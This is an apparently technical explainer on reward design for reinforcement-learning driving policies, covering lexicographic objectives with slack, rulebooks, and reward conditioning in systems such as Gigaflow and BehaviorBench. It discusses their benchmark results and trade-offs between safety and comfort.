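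A weighted sum can only approximate a ranking of objectives. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* that a low-priority reward can still dominate the sum if its scale is large enough.

A strict ranking of goals leaves the lower ones almost no influence, because options rarely tie exactly on the higher ones. Suppose collision avoidance is ranked first, and braking hard carries a crash risk of 0.1% while braking gently carries 0.3%. A policy that follows the ranking will brake hard every time. It would even refuse to set off, since a parked car is nearly always at less risk than a moving one.

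Practical methods therefore treat nearly equal actions as tied. A designer can set a *threshold*, a level beyond which further improvement does not count, or a *slack*, the largest acceptable shortfall from the best available action. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give the example of a journey, where "get there within 30 minutes" is a threshold and "take at most 20% longer than the fastest route" is a slack.

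In the braking example, suppose holding the speed carries a 6% collision risk. With a slack of one percentage point, both ways of braking remain allowed, and the policy takes the gentle one because it is more comfortable. With a slack of ten points, holding the speed is also allowed, and may well be the most comfortable option. The slack now determines how much collision risk the policy accepts for comfort, as the collision weight did in the weighted sum.

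### A ranked driving policy

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to cross a simulated junction by choosing among nine actions, seven for speed and two for lane changes. Their system narrows down the actions in four stages:

1. A fixed rule removes impossible lane changes.
2. A safety network removes actions that are too far below the safest one. It learns from a penalty of 1 for a collision or for a time to collision that is under three seconds and still falling.
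3. A second network does the same for traffic rules, with penalties for failing to give way, hesitating when the car has priority and being in the wrong lane for a turn.
4. A fixed rule chooses among the remaining actions, preferring to speed up to the limit but avoiding harsh acceleration and needless lane changes.

For comparison, they trained a network on a weighted sum of the same rewards. The table shows how often each policy failed in 1,000 random drives.

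| Policy | Collision | Failure to give way | Wrong lane for turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked goals | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked goals, safety estimated per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The ranking brought a large improvement, although a car that crashes in 3.6% of its drives is far from safe. Much of the result in the last row also comes from a different network, which estimates the danger from each surrounding vehicle separately. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the weighted sum without much success, but concede that good ones may exist. At one stage in training, the weighted-sum policy reduced its collisions by stopping abruptly in the road and waiting until all the traffic had cleared. *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later applied the same kind of ranking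 to a car among pedestrians in CARLA.

Li and Czarnecki still had to tune the system by hand, setting the safety slack at 0.2 for training and adjusting it before the tests. The slack applies at every step, so small shortfalls in safety can add up. By their formula, the total shortfall can reach the slack divided by (1 − γ), which is 20 with a discount factor of 0.99. Since a collision subtracts only 1, this limit does not rule out collisions. Limiting the total shortfall to 0.01 would require a slack of 0.0001, which would leave few actions to choose from when optimizing the lower-priority goals.

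Fixed thresholds have a different weakness in that they require very accurate estimates. With a threshold of −0.2 and the same discount factor, an error of just 0.002 in the network's estimate can distort what it learns. Li and Czarnecki therefore replaced the fixed thresholds of an earlier method with slacks.

Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate a further failure in a maze. A driving equivalent is a taxi whose first goal is to arrive, with a reward of 1 at the destination and a threshold of 1, and whose second goal is a smooth ride. With discounting, every action before the last is worth less than 1, so comfort never affects the taxi's choices. Without discounting, arrival is worth 1 however long it is delayed, so every action meets the threshold and the taxi always picks the smoothest option, which is to stay where it is.

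Their alternative adjusts the policy directly, improving the lower-priority goal only in directions that should not harm the higher-priority one. It can solve this type of maze but is unreliable, as only four of ten training runs reached 90% success. They also note that a designer can treat a ranking of goals as a series of constrained problems, adding one limit at a time in order of importance until no policy can meet them all.

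Skalse and colleagues likewise use multipliers to keep each higher-priority goal close to its best value while the policy improves on the next. Their algorithm maximises a weighted sum whose weights it keeps adjusting.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) presents a more flexible kind of ranking, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a *rulebook* measures how badly a drive violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might measure the time spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Under the second rule, a car that cannot avoid a collision should still slow down as much as it can. A rule with only two values, collision or no collision, would not encourage this.

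The designer ranks only those rules whose order matters. One of their examples resembles the parked car. The car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary and pass at a safe distance, by a shorter or a longer path. Not getting blocked ranks highest and path length lowest, while lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle are unranked relative to each other. This ranking makes stopping the worst choice and favors the shorter of the two wide paths. The choice between squeezing past and crossing the boundary stays undecided until the designer ranks lane keeping against clearance, and the car crosses if clearance ranks higher.

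The ranking can also settle questions of liability. Suppose the car will hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the opposite lane. If the rule against at-fault collisions ranks above the rule against collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane. A designer who disagrees can find what to change much more easily in the rulebook than in a table of weights.

Censi and colleagues use rulebooks to compare a planner's proposed paths, and *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses them to calculate a vehicle's controls. The ranking of rules is harder to apply in reinforcement learning because each action can lead to many outcomes. If a policy compares actions by their expected violations in strict order of priority, even a tiny difference in crash risk outweighs all lower-ranked rules.

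*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) avoids this by building the rulebook into an ordinary reward. It multiplies the reward for each rule by a coefficient between 0 and 1, with higher coefficients for higher ranks. But this turns the ranking back into weights, so with coefficients of 1 and 0.1, breaking the minor rule for 11 steps is worse than breaking the major rule equally badly for one step. Even a pure rulebook can contain weights, because Censi and colleagues allow designers to merge rules of equal rank by adding them with positive coefficients.

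### One gap in traffic under each method

The car from the earlier example is waiting to join a main road and can take a risky gap now or wait for a safe one. The table gives the highest crash risk at which each method would take the risky gap, for waits of three and six seconds. The CaRL rows are for a 1 km route that the car has yet to drive.

| Method | Three-second wait | Six-second wait |
|---|---|---|
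| Example reward, collision penalty of 20 | 8.1% | 14% |
| CaRL's reward, discount factor of 0.99 | 24% | 41% |
| CaRL's reward, discount factor of 0.999 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Collision limit, multiplier settled at 100 | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Safety ranked first, slack of one percentage point | 1% | 1% |

CaRL's reward has no large collision penalty to tune, so the discount factor largely determines how much a crash matters. With a factor of 0.99, the car loses only about ten seconds' worth of progress in a crash, and the reward permits more risk than the example reward does. Raising the factor to 0.999 makes the car about eight times as cautious, which might surprise a designer who only wanted the policy to look further ahead.

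With a collision limit, the multiplier depends on all the other risks the policy faces. If the rest of the route became more dangerous, the multiplier would rise and the car would reject gaps it used to take. The ranked policy accepts the same 1% risk whether the gap saves half a second or a minute, because it compares times only after ruling out the riskier actions.

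## Training one policy on many weightings

A designer who changes the collision penalty in the example reward from 20 to 40 normally has to train the policy again. *Reward conditioning* avoids the retraining by training a single policy on many weightings, with the weights given as an input. The same network can then drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights it receives.

### How reward conditioning works

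1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a set of weights at random for every driver.
2. It adds these weights to that driver's observation and hides them from all the other drivers.
3. At each step, it calculates the driver's reward with the driver's own weights, and PPO updates the one network that all the drivers share.
4. After training, the designer picks one set of weights and keeps it fixed while the car drives.

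Suppose the simulator draws the collision penalty in the example reward between 0 and 40. In the earlier example of joining a main road, taking the risky gap saves three seconds and is worthwhile if the crash risk is below 2.34/(penalty + 9). That limit is 26% for a driver with a penalty of 0, 8.1% at 20 and 4.8% at 40. One network can learn all three limits because the penalty is among its inputs. Without that input, it could at best treat every driver as if the penalty were 20, the average.

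The critic needs the weights too, because the same situation has a different value for each driver. If the jerk weight varies between 0 and 0.02, steady driving is worth 9.5 at one end of the range and 8.5 at the other. Without the weights, the critic would estimate about 9 for both drivers, and PPO would then treat steady driving as unusually good for the first and unusually bad for the second.

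Training a separate policy for each weighting would also give a choice of styles, but three values for each of ten weights would require 59,049 policies. A conditioned network also covers the values in between, but it has to learn many ways of driving with the same capacity and training budget.

### Gigaflow's drivers

Gigaflow is the main example of reward conditioning at scale. Every driver receives a reward of 1 for each waypoint and 1 for the final goal, but the other rewards and penalties vary. The table lists the ten quantities that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues draw at random, along with the values they chose for a long safety test after training.

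| Quantity | Range in training | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, before adding 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Comfort penalty for each limit broken, per step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Lane alignment weight | 0.00025 to 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Extra weight on speed against traffic | 0 to 1 | 1 |
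| Lane-centring weight | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.00375 |
| Preferred offset from the lane centre | −0.5 to 0.5 m | 0 m |
| Penalty for reversing, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| Distance at which a waypoint counts as reached | 2 to 12 m | 10 m |

With these ranges, some drivers do better by breaking the law. For a driver who will soon collect three rewards of 1, waiting ten seconds at a red light delays those rewards by 33 steps, which lowers their total value by about 0.1 at Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999. If the junction is clear, the tenth of drivers whose red-light penalty is below 0.1 therefore get a higher return by crossing on red. Gigaflow caps red lights at ten seconds, which keeps most drivers law-abiding. If the light stayed red for a minute, waiting would lose 0.54, and more than half of the drivers would do better by crossing.

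The simulator also varies each vehicle's length, from 0.8 to 7 m, and its response to the throttle and steering. The policy receives these values too, so the same network can control anything from a pedestrian to a lorry.

A full training run uses 38,400 simulated worlds with up to 150 drivers in each. The drivers cover 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The team puts the cost at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the whole run. The roads come from eight CARLA maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants.

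### Gigaflow's results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three benchmarks without further training. The table shows its results and those of the best earlier driver in their comparison.

| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best earlier driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboard test routes | Driving score | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | Driving score | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | Driving score | 92 | 83 |
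| nuPlan Val14, reactive traffic | Overall score | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | Collision rate | 0.43% | 4.59% |
| Waymax | Off-road rate | 0.43% | 1.11% |

The policy had trained on altered versions of the CARLA roads. The nuPlan and Waymax results are stronger evidence that it can handle new places, because both benchmarks use real streets that were absent from its training. In all three benchmarks, the policy received object positions and map data instead of camera images.

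The figure of 3 million km between incidents comes from the long safety test, in which copies of the policy drove every car with the settings in the table. The team removed the random variation in vehicle dynamics, used CARLA's ordinary traffic lights and let the policy act more often than in training. The result is more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes in America, but unlike human drivers, the policy shared the road only with cautious copies of itself.

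### Why varied drivers may make a policy more robust

If every driver has the same weights, each can learn exactly what the others will do. Suppose a driver is waiting to join a main road, and pulling out now carries a 6% risk of a crash. With a fixed collision penalty of 20, every waiting driver pulls out, so drivers on the main road can learn to expect it. If the penalty instead varies evenly across drivers from 0 to 40, those with a penalty below 30 pull out and the other quarter wait. A driver on the main road cannot observe the waiting driver's penalty, so they have to be ready for both.

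Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give this as one reason for conditioning. Their policy has to cope with drivers whose styles and destinations are hidden, including some who change lanes often or favour one side of the lane. They also point out that the designer need not know good weights before training. If the best driving style lies within the ranges, the designer can look for it afterwards. The same training run can then provide both chaotic traffic and a comfortable driver.

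Gigaflow's benchmark results do not show how much of the robustness comes from varied drivers, because Gigaflow also trained for far longer than its competitors and included drivers made inattentive on purpose. The Tartu policies of Sisask and colleagues also used conditioning, but they still relied on oncoming cars to make room for them.

### Evidence that the weights change the driving

A network could in principle drive the same way regardless of the reward weights. To check for this, Sisask and colleagues recorded road departures and collisions during the last tenth of one training run.

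Drivers with a very low off-road weight left the road more often, but raising the weight above about 0.25 did not reduce departures further. At 10 m/s, a weight of 0.25 already gives a penalty of 0.5, as much as the reward for two waypoints, and leaving the road rarely benefits a driver. The simulator draws the weight uniformly between 0 and 1, so roughly three-quarters of the drivers leave the road about equally often despite their different weights.

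49% of collisions involved a vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of random pairs of vehicles would include one. Pairs in which both weights were below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. When one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that this is because avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what a careful driver can do alone.

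In BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues used one conditioned network to create three kinds of driver. These are four of the nine settings that differ between the drivers:

| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Minimum time to collision | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |

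They tested each driver in difficult scenes with traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard rule for keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The aggressive driver collided most, while the normal and cautious drivers collided equally rarely. The cautious driver broke far more comfort limits than the normal one, even though its comfort weight was twice as large.

Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the "cautious" setting's harsh ride to its low speed limit, which had the same effect in their test described earlier, and to its large time-to-collision threshold, which makes the car keep adjusting its speed. The sizes of the penalties support this explanation. Each step above the speed limit subtracts 0.1, as does each step below the time-to-collision threshold, while breaking one comfort limit subtracts only 0.033. With an eight-second threshold, a car closing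 on another at 5 m/s receives the 0.1 penalty whenever the gap is under 40 m, so braking harshly can increase the return.

They also changed the normal driver's settings one at a time. Cutting the collision weight from 3 to 0.3 raised at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9% over 1,000 scenes, a difference that could be due to chance. The penalty also includes 0.1 per metre per second of speed, so for a crash at 10 m/s it fell only from 4 to 1.3. Switching off the time-to-collision penalty raised the average speed by 0.74 m/s. Reducing the alignment weight about fiftyfold had no clear effect, probably because the other terms already keep the car parallel to its lane.

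### Self-play policies in unfamiliar traffic

BehaviorBench also shows what can happen without conditioning. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies through self-play with fixed reward weights, then placed them among other kinds of driver. The table gives results in the same 1,000 difficult scenes for one policy trained on the simple reward for goals, collisions and leaving the road.

| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
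|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART, a network that imitates recorded drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Aggressive conditioned drivers | 3.6% | 79.3% |
| Normal conditioned drivers | 5.0% | 73.7% |
| Cautious conditioned drivers | 5.1% | 69.6% |
| Recorded human drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The last row exaggerates the problem, because recorded cars follow their original paths even when another car is in the way. In the other rows, all the drivers could react to the policy, yet it still caused seven to ten times as many collisions among unfamiliar drivers as among copies of itself. It did no better among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones, so dangerous traffic does not fully explain the collisions.

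Over 100 billion training steps, the collision rate among copies of the policy stayed close to zero, while the rate in IDM traffic remained about ten times higher and did not steadily improve. A more complex reward, with terms for comfort and lane keeping, made the gap even larger. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policies had overfitted to the drivers they trained with.

Their results only weakly support their description of Gigaflow's conditioning as a compelling solution. In IDM traffic, their normal conditioned driver had an at-fault collision rate of 3.7%, almost the same as the 4.0% of the unconditioned policy above. The two policies also differed in their rewards and controls. A fairer comparison would be with the complex-reward policy, which shares most of the conditioned policy's reward terms and had the larger gap. Gigaflow also trained for ten times as many steps, so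 conditioning may need more training to show its full benefit.

### Conditioning in newer systems

Several systems from 2026 use reward conditioning in other settings. Rowe and colleagues use it to train the teacher for their camera-based policy, expecting a mix of cautious and aggressive drivers to make the teacher more robust. In *Pictura*, Yin and colleagues train directly on rendered camera views and supply the weights as numbers alongside the images. In their simulator, a driver that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light must stop for the rest of the episode, whatever its weights. So even a driver with a low collision weight loses its future rewards when it crashes, which should make the traffic less reckless than in Tartu, where careless drivers keep driving.

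*TerraZero* (2026) combines conditioning with other sources of variety. Its simulator adds road users controlled by fixed rules, including pedestrians who cross between junctions, cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and construction workers beside closed lanes. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues argue that a single network playing against itself can settle into behavior that works only with copies of itself, and that drivers it doesn't control help prevent this.

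Their policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan's Val14, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. On the 80 harder interPlan scenarios it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner. Wu and colleagues credit the interPlan result to training on similar rare situations, but they did not test how much conditioning contributed. Conditioning also let them choose reward weights for each benchmark without retraining the policy. This is useful, but it could account for the 0.4-point lead over Gigaflow.

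*SHRED* (2026) criticizes Gigaflow for giving its drivers the same vehicle dynamics and method of choosing goals, so that most of their diversity comes from the conditioning inputs to one network. SHRED gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards, dynamics and goals, so a cyclist differs from a car in more than size and a few reward weights.

### Fitting the weights to a passenger

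If a policy takes weights as an input, each passenger could have their own set. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* treats speed, comfort and other goals as separate returns and leaves the choice of weights until later. Surmann and colleagues apply this to a camera-based policy in CARLA that takes preference weights as part of its input. Changing the weights alters the driving style without retraining, even during a drive.

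Few passengers could name a suitable jerk weight, but they could compare rides. Suppose a brisk ride averages 10 m/s with a (j/2)² of 2, while a calm one averages 8 m/s with a (j/2)² of 0.5. With the usual lane offset and jerk weight of 0.01, the example reward is 0.075 per step for the brisk ride and 0.070 for the calm one. For a passenger who prefers the calm ride, the jerk weight must be above 0.0133, the value at which the two rides earn equal rewards.

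A second comparison can set an upper limit. If the same passenger finds a ride at 6 m/s with a (j/2)² of 0.1 too slow to be worth the extra comfort, the jerk weight must be below 0.05. The car could then use a value between the two limits, if training covered it. Passengers' real choices are less consistent, so a practical system would need more comparisons and some allowance for mistakes.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also suggest fitting the weights to recorded driving, adjusting them until the policy drives as much as possible like an ideal recorded driver. This requires many simulated drives but no further training. It can work only if some setting of the weights produces human-like driving, and Chang and colleagues warn that policies trained through self-play can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. On a realism test, BehaviorBench's three conditioned drivers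 scored between 0.68 and 0.69 in the difficult scenes, compared with 0.64 for the simple-reward policy and 0.74 for SMART, which learned from human data.

Passengers should not control every weight, because other people bear part of the risk. A manufacturer could fix the collision, red-light and off-road weights and let the passenger adjust comfort and speed. That separation is imperfect, because removing the comfort penalty in BehaviorBench also made the car faster. Each driving style offered would need its own safety tests.

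### The choices that remain

Distelzweig and colleagues point out that with conditioning, designers choose the ranges from which the simulator draws weights, rather than the weights themselves. Those ranges determine both the traffic during training and the driving styles available afterwards. If they are too narrow, the policy may rely on other drivers behaving as it would, and if they are too wide, much of the training goes into driving that is too reckless for the road. Some bad behaviour may also carry over to careful settings, as the Tartu policy's detours around red lights may have done.

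Someone also has to choose the weights for use on the road, and setting every safety weight to its maximum is not necessarily best. Sisask and colleagues set all their weights to the maximum for their benchmark tests. The simulator draws six of these weights independently for each driver, so only about one driver in a million has all six in the top tenth of their values. One of their models trained on roughly 60 million individual drives, about 60 of which would have had such a combination. The network therefore had to generalize to that setting largely from its training at others.

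A designer could sample the weights intended for road use more often during training, but would then have to choose them before training ends. Using a weight outside the training ranges is riskier still. Gigaflow never trained with a collision weight above 3, so setting it to 30 would not necessarily make it drive more carefully. Changing the weights also cannot correct behaviour that the reward has no term for, such as stopping at stop signs in the Tartu reward.
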